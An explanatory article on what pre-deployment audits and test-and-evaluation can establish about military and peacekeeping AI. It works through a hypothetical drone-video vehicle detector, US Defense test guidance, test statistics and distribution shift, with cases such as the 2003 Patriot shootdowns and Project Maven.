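# What audits of military and peacekeeping AI before deployment can and cannot establish

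## What is a pre-deployment audit, and which systems does it cover?

A pre-deployment audit is a structured check of an AI system against stated criteria before anyone uses it in the field. Auditors may examine how the system behaves, the records of how its makers built it, or both. Armed forces call most of this work test and evaluation. Testers gather data on what a system does, and evaluators judge those data against criteria. United Nations peacekeeping missions need similar checks for the software that helps them watch an area or anticipate an attack on a village.

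A vehicle detector for drone video is a good running example because one of the best-known US military AI programmes began with a similar system. According to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from a US policy organisation, drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it. The core function of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, was to find and label objects in that video automatically. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the project's first product went to the Middle East that December after six months of research and development, and recognised objects in footage from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones.

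In simplified form, five parties handle a detector of this kind. A developer trains a model on thousands of video frames in which people have marked the vehicles, and delivers it as a file. Given an image, the model draws boxes around possible vehicles and gives each box a confidence score. An integrator, the organisation that joins the model to data feeds, interfaces and other software, installs it in the analysts' ground station. The integrator also sets the score above which a box appears on screen, and may compress the model to run on the available hardware. A tester runs the system on video whose contents are already known, and later has analysts use it. An approving authority reads the tester's report and decides which units may use the detector, and for what. The user is an analyst who sees a box around an unclear shape and has to decide whether to report it.

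The system changes between the developer and the analyst who uses it. The developer's accuracy figure applies to the original model file, but the analyst works with a compressed model, a threshold someone else chose and a video link that drops out. Testers therefore have to record the test article, which is the exact version and configuration they tested.

### Verification, validation and the kinds of audit

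Verification is the check that a system meets its written specification. Validation is the check that it serves the purpose for which its users want it. If the specification counts parked trucks and the analysts need to find moving convoys, the detector can pass verification and still fail validation. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation dataset", which is something else: the data on which they tune a model during development.)

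In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use an existing distinction between process audits, which cover a supplier's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which cover the properties of the system itself. A process audit of the detector might establish that two people labelled every frame and that an engineer signed off the training run, but not whether the detector finds trucks. Kim and colleagues want auditors to do both kinds of audit. They acknowledge that their framework does not establish a causal link from good process to good outcomes, and they rely on that link as a widely accepted premise. They also use "audit" more narrowly than the sense above, for checks of outcomes, mostly after deployment, and call the combined, continuing check "assurance".

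Who does the checking also matters. The maker knows the system best but has an interest in a good result. An outsider has less of a conflict of interest but, as Kim and colleagues note, may lack access to critical data. The buyer is somewhere between the two and, unlike them, can set conditions in the purchase contract. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, describe procurement rules as a kind of soft law because a ministry can make particular tests a condition of purchase. Military test agencies do not fit neatly into these categories, since they are outside the programme buying the detector but belong to the armed service that wants it.

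### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers run developmental tests while a system is being built, to find faults and check whether it meets technical and contractual requirements. Operational testing takes place before fielding and checks whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system in realistic conditions. For the detector, a developmental test might measure how many vehicles it finds from a given altitude and whether it keeps up with the frame rate. An operational test would have ordinary analysts use it on live video for a full shift and compare what they report with what was on the ground.

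The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes the traditional order of testing. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. A system that passes both is cleared for fielding. The service later declares an initial operating capability, meaning that an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. Full capability may take several more years.

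That order suits aircraft better than machine learning. Developers retrain a model whenever conditions change, and each retrained version is in a sense a new product that needs both kinds of test. The National Academies committee found no clear distinction between the two phases for AI capabilities. Maven never went through the sequence in the normal way. Its tools were added to major programmes already in service, outside the usual acquisition process. Work on Maven produced a testing method that cut evaluation time from months to hours, in which vendors submitted models for scoring against test sets withheld from them. The committee cautioned that such tools measure a model's accuracy in isolation and do not yet fully address the larger system around it.

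US testers are now trying to merge developmental and operational testing. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes planning combined, integrated tests with the developmental testers. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon still needed to update its test policies to support modernisation.

### Who tests what in the United States

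Two US documents describe the division of labour in some detail. One, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), is advisory and intended for government test teams. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a slide deck by Jordan and Sparrow (2025), places guidebooks below instructions and manuals, which contain the high-level procedures on what is required.

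The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict and can change with small changes in input. The models are often opaque, with a very large number of parameters and a complex dependence on their training data, and configurations change fast. According to the guidebook, all this makes it harder for test teams to generalise from particular tests. It proposes mostly organisational remedies. Testers should join a project at the prototype stage, help to write requirements that a feasible test programme can check, and inform the concept of employment, which is the plan for how people will use the system. The guidebook does not focus on programs that follow rules written by people, because it considers ordinary software testing sufficient for them.

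The other document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (December 2024), is binding on the department. It covers operational testing and live fire testing of survivability and lethality. It requires the programme manager, the official in charge of the purchase, to give the service's operational test agency access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and to set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The test agency chooses the data for its own tests and withholds them from the developer. The manager and the testers together appoint a "trusted agent", who helps the agency maintain the test sets. DOT&E decides on exceptions for programmes on its oversight list. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for certain major programmes and advises on the strategies of others under developmental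 oversight.

Much of the manual's substance lies in how it separates four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Purpose | Relation to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model; never a basis for judging operational performance | The developer uses it; testers must have access |
| Validation | Tuning the model; comes from the same population as the training data | The developer uses it during development |
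| Test | Measuring the finished model; may come from the same population again | Developer and testers share it |
| Independent test | Measuring operational performance; represents field conditions and includes unfamiliar and erroneous inputs | The developer does not see it |

The detector performance figure in a vendor's brochure will normally rest on data of the third kind. Data of the fourth kind provide the evidence closest to the conditions of the analyst's night shift, and no item in that set may appear in any of the others. The Department of Defense manual permits operational testers to examine the model on its own, but requires them to examine it as integrated with the rest of the system and its human operators, and to consider how compression or conversion has affected it.

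Neither document appears to have been replaced yet. In July 2026, the official list of publications from the Department of War (the department's name since late 2025), *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual with its original date and no change number. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the guidebook under 27 February 2025 and shows no second version in its entries up to April 2026, although Jordan and Sparrow were already seeking participants for a second version in June 2025. A more general framework may supersede both. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) notes that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 called for a cross-functional team to be set up by June 2026 to write department-wide standards and testing procedures for AI models.

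### The systems at issue

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 GAO study that counted more than 300 AI projects under way in the Pentagon. GAO surveyed officials on ten of them, with tasks that included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. For an audit, military AI systems fall into five groups, which differ mainly in how easily a tester can tell a right output from a wrong one.

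- Target recognition, to which the vehicle detector belongs. The output is a label and a score, and somebody can usually establish what was really there.
- Decision support, which ranks targets, routes or courses of action. Often no single correct answer exists to score against.
- Language models, which generate text, and agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and keeping memory. The same request can yield different outputs on different occasions.
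- Autonomous vehicles, in which a mistake of perception can turn into a movement before a person has seen it.
- Early-warning and surveillance tools of peacekeeping missions, which look for rare events in places where records are poor.

The US documents cover this list unevenly, and none of them governs UN missions. The Department of Defense manual centres on supervised learning, the technique behind the detector, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature, so the department's general rules for testing software presumably apply to such systems. The department's guidebook also defers the problems of generative AI to later releases. A companion volume, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), has covered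 autonomous systems since September 2025.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. If that account is right, the military was using a class of model for targeting that its own manual had no AI-specific procedure for testing.

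### The decision to field

In US practice, the power to put a system into service lies with a milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may proceed to its next phase. This official weighs the test results together with need, cost and time, and weapons also undergo a legal review. The same test results can justify different decisions. A commander with too few analysts might sensibly accept a detector that misses a third of the vehicles if nobody would otherwise watch the video, while one who plans to strike based on its output might refuse it.

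Officials can change how they weigh risks even when the evidence stays the same. Courtney quotes the Secretary of War's January 2026 memorandum, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The same memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board with power to waive non-statutory requirements, and directed officials to arrange for new commercial models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. A project may also continue despite a known risk. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials in the GAO survey told the auditors their teams had identified risks in operational use, though some of those projects were at an early stage.

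### From a result to a claim about the field

Every audit result describes how a specific test article performed on specific measures under specific conditions. In an invented example, the tester reports that build 12 of the detector, running on ground-station hardware, marked 90 per cent of the vehicles in 1,000 daylight clips from two desert ranges, and that 80 per cent of its marks were right. The result of a records inspection has the same form, but the tester examines documents instead of clips.

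The approving authority wants to know whether analysts can rely on the detector next month over a valley where nobody has tested it. To conclude from the test result that they can, one has to assume that the installed software is still build 12, that the valley resembles the ranges, that the vehicles of interest resemble those in the clips, and that analysts will treat the detector's marks sensibly. The 90 per cent figure supports none of these assumptions, so each needs its own argument.

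An assurance case sets out such arguments in writing. The Pentagon's developmental test office, as cited by Courtney, defines it as a structured argument, supported by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a specific range of operational contexts. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. For the detector, the main claim might be that analysts can safely use it as a prompt to look closer, on daylight video of desert terrain from one type of drone. Those limits are its operating envelope, the stated set of places, conditions, users and tasks for which the system is approved. Narrower claims support the main one. The claim that the installed build is the tested build can rest on a comparison of file checksums, which is close to conclusive. The claim that the terrain resembles the test ranges may rest on a few hundred sample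 images and an expert's opinion. Listing each claim with its evidence helps a reviewer see that the second needs more scrutiny.

The US services have no common rule for how much evidence is enough. Courtney writes that each service's test authority sets its own thresholds for valid statistical methods, sample sizes and adversarial scenarios. If the Air Force had a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case, and would evaluate the model from the beginning.

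## What does a good test score prove, and how many trials does it take?

Suppose 200 of the tester's 1,000 desert clips show one vehicle each and the other 800 show none. Build 12 of the detector marks 180 of the vehicles and misses 20. It also draws a box in 45 of the empty clips, around a rock or the shadow of a wall. A confusion matrix is a table of these counts, arranged by whether the clip shows a vehicle and whether the detector marked one.

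| | Vehicle present | No vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector draws a box | 180 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 225 |
| Detector draws no box | 20 (false negatives) | 755 (true negatives) | 775 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come from this table.

- Accuracy is the share of all clips that the detector got right: 935 of 1,000, or 93.5 per cent.
- Precision is the share of its boxes that were right: 180 of 225, or 80 per cent.
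- Recall is the share of vehicles that it marked: 180 of 200, or 90 per cent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of empty clips in which it drew a box: 45 of 800, or 5.6 per cent.

The Department of Defense manual requires test strategies to include metrics such as the first three. Accuracy is the easiest of them to misread. A detector that never drew a box would score 80 per cent, because it would be right about all 800 empty clips. The problem gets worse as the target gets rarer. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless.

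Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither counts true negatives. For the same reason, they can understate the burden of false alarms. If the clips last 30 seconds, an analyst watching empty desert would see about seven false boxes an hour, and more than 50 in an eight-hour shift.

The integrator can trade precision against recall by changing the score above which the detector draws a box. A lower threshold detects more vehicles but also mistakes more rocks for vehicles. Practitioners often combine the two measures in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.85 for build 12. A detector with 90 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall would have the same F1 score but miss twice as many vehicles. The department's guidebook cautions that decision makers rarely consider two such models equally good, and asks testers to check that the chosen measure reflects what users need.

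### The error that an average can hide

Suppose a later build also labels each vehicle as military or civilian. The tester tries it on 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are military because the footage comes from military ranges. The build labels 880 of the military vehicles correctly and 70 of the 100 civilian ones. Its accuracy is 95 per cent. For the label "military", its precision is almost 97 per cent and its recall almost 98 per cent. Yet it has called 30 of the 100 civilian vehicles military. A unit choosing targets from this output needs that number most, and none of the three headline measures shows it. (Precision would also fall on a road where most of the traffic is civilian.)

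The guidebook describes two ways of averaging recall over several classes. Micro-averaging pools all the cases, so the 900 military vehicles largely determine the result, which is 95 per cent. Macro-averaging gives each class equal weight, and the result is 84 per cent. Reporting recall separately for each class is better than using either average.

### Confidence intervals and the rule of three

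Most models of this kind are deterministic, so the same frame always produces the same box. The uncertainty in a test score comes from the choice of frames. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) attributes the apparently random behaviour of such models to variation in field data caused by sensor noise, faulty equipment and the environment. A tester therefore treats the clips as a sample and uses them to estimate the rate over all similar clips the ranges could have supplied.

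For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Build 12's recall was measured on the 200 clips with vehicles, not on all 1,000, so the interval is 90 per cent plus or minus 4 points. The later build's error rate on civilian vehicles was measured on only 100 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 39 per cent. The "95 per cent" means that if a tester repeated the exercise many times with fresh clips, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The true rate here is the rate for footage like the sample, which was shot in the desert in daylight.

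The formula fails when the detector makes no mistakes, because an observed failure rate of zero gives an interval of no width, even after only ten trials. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. A better 95 per cent upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, since any higher rate would make a run without failures even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

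By this rule, 300 clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 30,000 support a bound of 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test plan that allows for one failure needs about 470 trials to support the same 1 per cent claim. With recorded video, 30,000 half-minute clips add up to 250 hours, which is manageable once people have labelled them. But 30,000 live trials with a real drone and a real truck would take more than eight years at ten runs a day.

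### When 3,000 images count as 144

Both formulas assume independent trials, and video frames are rarely independent. Frames from one flight share the light, the altitude, the camera and often the same trucks. A detector that correctly handles one frame will probably handle the next, so the second frame adds little evidence. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images in each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

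If a test uses 3,000 images from 30 flights, 100 from each, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8. The images then carry about as much information as 144 independent ones. If the detector makes no mistakes, a tester who ignores the grouping would claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but the corrected bound is about 2 per cent.

More images from the same flights add little information. With 1,000 images per flight, or 30,000 in all, the effective sample grows from 144 to 149, and it can never exceed 150 with only 30 flights. Spreading the original 3,000 images over 60 flights would raise the effective sample to about 278. A programme with a fixed budget should generally spend it on more flights.

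The weak point of the calculation is ρ, because a test with no failures provides no data on how failures cluster. The tester has to borrow a value from earlier tests or assume one, so the corrected bound is only approximate. Even so, a vendor who quotes the number of images without the number of flights, places and days they came from has left out most of what a buyer needs to judge the claim.

### Results for subgroups

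Build 12's 90 per cent is an average over whatever mix of vehicles and backgrounds the ranges happened to have. An approving authority may need separate figures for each terrain, season and type of vehicle. For a system that flags armed people, the authority would want to know how often it flags farmers carrying tools.

Splitting the test results into subgroups widens the confidence intervals. A subgroup with a quarter of the vehicles has an interval twice as wide, so 90 per cent recall has a margin of 8 points on 50 vehicles, compared with 4 points on 200. Two terrains, four seasons and five vehicle types make 40 subgroups, which leaves an average of five vehicles in each. If the detector finds all five in one subgroup, the result is still compatible with a miss rate of 45 per cent. Among 40 intervals at the 95 per cent level, about two should miss the true value by chance. An alarming result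 in one subgroup may therefore be due to chance, which testers can check by collecting more cases of that kind.

Testers therefore have to choose which subgroups to test. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), an Acquisition Innovation Research Center report for the Pentagon's operational test office, tries one way to choose in an experiment. The method, systematic inclusion/exclusion, comes from work for Project Maven. The researchers trained 31 small object detectors on RarePlanes, a public collection of satellite images of aircraft, each time leaving one condition, such as a season or a type of landscape, out of the training data. They then compared the detectors' scores on images with and without the omitted condition.

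Leaving out a level of image resolution, landscape or hour of day significantly affected precision, recall and F1. Leaving out a season significantly affected only recall, so a tester who looked only at precision would have missed it. A randomly generated control label had no significant effect, which suggests that the method was not just finding patterns in noise. Different factors may matter for trucks in drone video than for aircraft in satellite images, but a test team could run the same procedure on its own data. The procedure requires a new model for every omission, and the research team notes that the number of models becomes unmanageable once testers consider combinations of conditions.

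### Errors in the answer key

All these scores compare the detector's output with labels, and the labels can be wrong. On a range, the tester knows what each vehicle is because the test team parked it there. With footage from operations, usually nobody has checked the vehicle up close, and an annotator has judged it from the same few pixels the model was given. In those pixels, a pickup carrying fighters can look exactly like one carrying vegetables. Armies also build decoys to make observers misidentify what they see. The Department of Defense guidebook lists mislabelled data among the defects that testers can help to find.

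Label errors lower a good detector's score if they are unrelated to the detector's own errors. If 5 per cent of yes-or-no labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 95 per cent, and one that is right 98 per cent of the time scores about 93 per cent.

Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they raise the score. They are likely when the same team labelled the training data and the test data. In the earlier example, suppose ten of the 900 vehicles labelled military were really civilian, and the build called them military too. The tester would count all ten as successes. The build would actually have got 40 of 110 civilian vehicles wrong, an error rate of 36 per cent instead of the measured 30, although only 1 per cent of the labels were wrong. A second annotator will catch slips, but the same decoy can fool both annotators.

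Label quality also limits how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a test of 30,000 clips contains about 300 wrong labels. A detector that was always right would disagree with all of them, and the tester would have to investigate each disagreement before claiming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A detector that agreed with every label would have reproduced the annotators' mistakes.

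### Why testers cannot try everything

Testers have to sample because an autonomous system can face too many combinations of conditions to test them all. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems puts the total at billions to trillions. The factors it lists include weather (sun angle, cloud, wind), terrain (vegetation, snow, surface hardness), clutter (pedestrians, wildlife, other vehicles) and the enemy's actions. Fifteen factors with five settings each give about 30 billion combinations.

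Testers can evaluate an aircraft without flying every combination of height, speed and weather. They test at selected points and interpolate, because they know from physics that performance changes smoothly except in known places, such as near the speed of sound. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, says that machine learning has no such theory. A detector that works at 1,000 and 3,000 metres may fail at 2,000. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems adds that poor performance can occur intermittently throughout the range of conditions, not only at its edges.

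The department's main response is to use statistical design to choose test points. A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen settings. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2021) explains that this lets testers measure the effect of each factor, but that most complex systems have too many factors to test this way. A covering array is a much smaller set of tests that includes every pair of settings, or every triple, at least once. For ten factors with two settings each, a full factorial design needs 1,024 tests, but six tests can cover every pair.

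Testing only enough combinations to cover every pair of conditions can miss a failure or leave its cause unclear. Suppose a vehicle detector is tested by day or night, in desert or forest, on parked or moving vehicles. Four of the eight combinations cover every pair: day-desert-parked, day-forest-moving, night-desert-moving and night-forest-parked. If the detector fails only on vehicles moving through forest at night, all four tests will pass. If instead the fourth test fails, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is night with forest, night with parked vehicles, or some other combination. The 2021 framework acknowledges that a covering array can detect a fault without identifying its cause.

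Testers can also measure how much of the space a dataset covers. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of a given number of settings that appear in the dataset. Testers first have to divide continuous quantities such as altitude into bands. The result depends heavily on how they describe the inputs, as *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out for combinatorial testing in general. For example, a test set can have complete coverage without including any dusty conditions if nobody listed dust as a factor.

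The Department of Defense manual describes combinatorial testing as "pseudo-exhaustive", which overstates what the testing shows. Coverage shows only that the tester tried a combination of conditions, and the detector may still fail under it. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a single trial without a failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center is more cautious and calls the measurement of test adequacy for machine learning "nascent".

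The guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends sequential testing, in which the results of each round decide where the next trials go, and Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with prior knowledge. Both can save many trials. But a tester who stops as soon as the results look good will overstate them unless the analysis allows for that stopping rule. With Bayesian methods, a team might count earlier simulation as 700 trials without a failure, add 300 real ones, and claim an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Because 70 per cent of that evidence would be simulated, a reviewer should ask what justifies giving the simulation so much weight.

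The department's guidebook on autonomous systems treats adequate coverage as the most important problem that design of experiments can address. Its guidebook on AI-enabled systems is more cautious, warning that the method tends to overestimate how predictable a model is and to miss its worst behaviour. It recommends assessing average and worst-case performance separately, and deliberately searching for failures when assessing the worst case.

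The warning applies to interpolation between chosen test points. A random sample does not require the model to behave smoothly. If 30,000 independent clips are drawn at random from the footage that analysts will see, and the model handles them all without failure, the result supports an average failure rate below 1 in 10,000. It does not show where the remaining failures are or protect against an enemy who looks for them. The random draw is the hardest condition to meet, because the footage that analysts will see does not exist yet.

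## What happens to the result when field conditions differ from the test data?

Build 12 found 90 per cent of the vehicles in daylight clips from two desert ranges. If a unit uses it in a mountain valley in January, the footage will be different. The confidence interval around the 90 per cent does not cover that difference, because it allows only for chance in the choice of clips.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers and testers used and the data the system receives in the field. Statisticians distinguish three kinds.

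- Changed inputs (covariate shift). The images look different, but the right answer for any given image stays the same. Snow covers the ground, the drone carries a new sensor, or the unit moves to another country.
- A changed base rate (label shift). Vehicles and empty ground look as they did in the test, but vehicles are rarer or more common.
- A changed meaning (concept shift). The same image now calls for a different answer. When annotators labelled the data, mostly fighters drove a certain pickup with a covered bed. A year later, families fleeing the fighting drive the same pickups.

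*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' study for the Air Force, describes some less obvious reasons that field data can differ from test data. Dirt builds up on a lens, a landscape slowly changes, or a technician updates the sensor's software. These shifts are often gradual, so performance can decline for months before anyone notices.

### The arithmetic of a falling base rate

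A changed base rate is the easiest kind of shift to calculate. Suppose the integrator raises build 12's threshold slightly, so that its recall falls to 80 per cent and its false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. The table shows what an analyst would get from 10,000 clips as vehicles become rarer.

| Base rate | Clips with a vehicle | Correct boxes | False boxes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in the test) | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
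| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

Every row uses the same model. At a base rate of 10 per cent, almost two boxes in three are right. At 1 per cent, only one in seven is right, because the detector has far more empty clips, relative to occupied ones, in which to make mistakes.

With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate π, precision is rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). Equivalently, the odds that a box is right are r/f times the odds that a clip shows a vehicle. Here r/f is 16, so a base rate of 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, gives odds of 16 to 99 that a box is right, a precision of about 14 per cent. Build 12's original threshold gives the same ratio, which is why its precision in the test was also 80 per cent. To get back to 64 per cent precision at a base rate of 1 per cent, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from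 5 per cent to about 0.45 per cent without losing any recall.

Tests tend to overstate a detector's precision in the field because testers fill the test set with vehicles to measure recall. At a realistic base rate of 1 per cent, they would need 20,000 clips to include 200 vehicles. A buyer should therefore ask for recall and the false-alarm rate, and use them to calculate precision at the base rate expected in the field. This calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate will be the same in the field as in the test, which is reasonable only if the vehicles and empty ground look similar in both.

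### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down an American and a British fighter, Fox News reported. Patriot was not a machine-learning system, but it classified radar tracks largely automatically. The incidents show that when real threats are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of a system's alerts even if its error rate is very low.

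A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its investigation into how Patriot missile batteries performed in the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties through the same airspace. The system classified two friendly aircraft as attacking missiles, and the batteries shot them down, killing three crew members.

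Nine correct engagements and two wrong ones give a precision of 82 per cent. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports this as a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent of engagements and calls it unacceptable. Yet two errors in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. The designers had heavy missile attacks in mind. In such an attack, with 900 missiles correctly engaged instead of nine, the same two errors would have left precision at 99.8 per cent.

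Ordinary testing could not have ruled out an error this rare. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake. Even the war gave only a rough estimate, since two events are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000.

The task force made a similar point about scale. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, it estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very improbable failures could lead to a shootdown. It also found that the electronic system aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries had weak links to the rest of the air-defence network, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force cautioned that it often lacked the data to establish exact causes.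 The base rate explains why a rare misclassification made up so large a share of the engagements, but the misclassification itself had other causes.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, published in April 2003, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane while Iraq's air force was grounded. He was right that there were almost no enemy aircraft in the air. But a rule against firing at aeroplanes would not have protected crews whose aircraft the Patriot system had mistaken for missiles. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

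The same arithmetic can also make a weak detector look good. In the podcast conversation *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, says people have told her that recognition errors would matter less in a naval war in the Pacific. They argue that civilian ships would have had time to leave and almost everything in a given area of sea would be hostile. On this view, the algorithms are good enough if they can detect that something is there, even if they cannot tell which ship it is.

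A detector that marks every ship has a recall of 100 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent, so its precision equals the base rate. If nine ships in ten are hostile, nine marks in ten will be right, but the detector has contributed nothing to that figure. The figure depends entirely on the planners being right that civilian ships have left, which no test of the model can confirm. Manson adds that commanders would have to be very careful of their own vessels. In 2003, the Patriot batteries hit friendly forces by mistake.

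### Maven outside the desert

Project Maven is an example of changed inputs, although much of the public evidence comes from Manson's reporting and little from published test reports. The early algorithms did poorly even before anyone moved them to a new setting. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of Maven's detections in early use in Somalia were wrong. That means a precision below 50 per cent, which could reflect a bad model, a low base rate or both.

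Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. Manson also said that in Ukraine in 2022 the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow. They could not distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets either, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, but this range covers several changes at once, so it does not isolate the effect of snow. The scores began to recover after the team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain their models.

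Some of the trouble in Ukraine came from data transmission, not recognition. Manson told the American radio programme Fresh Air (2026) that data sometimes crossed the Atlantic four times, which caused delays of eight seconds and occasional lost packets. Testing the model alone on snowy images would not have revealed these problems.

The best-known comparison with people dates from 2024. According to War on the Rocks, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, against 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are now old, and the same article notes that the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking to measure whether the gap has narrowed, so nobody outside the programme can say whether Maven is still behind. The figures are also hard to apply elsewhere without the number of trials, the terrain and a definition of "correct".

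Object recognition is only one part of Maven. The Washington policy institute CSIS's explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) distinguishes the target-recognition models from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays their detections alongside other intelligence. It cites an assessment in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using the platform matched one that had needed more than 2,000 in 2003. That is evidence of efficiency, and a team could achieve it even with a recognition model that was wrong 40 per cent of the time, if people caught the mistakes.

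Human analysts' performance is as useful to an auditor as the detector's. Manson says that Maven's early testers struggled to judge the algorithms partly because they had no human baseline. If a detector's recall falls from 90 to 60 per cent in snow, the approving authority needs to know whether the analysts' recall falls too. If analysts working alone find 65 per cent of the vehicles in snow, the detector may still be worth having, but if they find 84 per cent, it may distract them from vehicles they would have found unaided.

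### The Air Force trial described in 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a trial that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program first performed well with data from a sensor viewing one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the data came from a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data and found the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

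The trial changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles together, so it is impossible to tell from the result which change reduced accuracy. Simpson also gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. Military Times has since described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but according to Defense One it came from a test. The evidence is an official's description of one experiment. It shows that a change of sensor and viewpoint can severely reduce a recogniser's accuracy without lowering its confidence, but not how often this happens.

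A typical classifier can be falsely confident because it divides its confidence among the labels it was trained on. It has to give an unfamiliar object one of those labels, and ordinary training does not ensure a low score when it does. An analyst who sees "missile, 90 per cent" naturally reads it as a nine-in-ten chance of a missile. That reading is valid only if testers have checked, on footage like the analyst's, that nine in ten detections with that score are correct.

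### Holding out whole sites, sensors and periods

Testers can expose some of these failures before deployment by changing how they choose the test set. Developers often split their images at random into training and test sets. Frames from the same flight then end up in both sets, so many test images are nearly the same as images used in training. The score therefore measures how well the model handles more footage from places in its training data.

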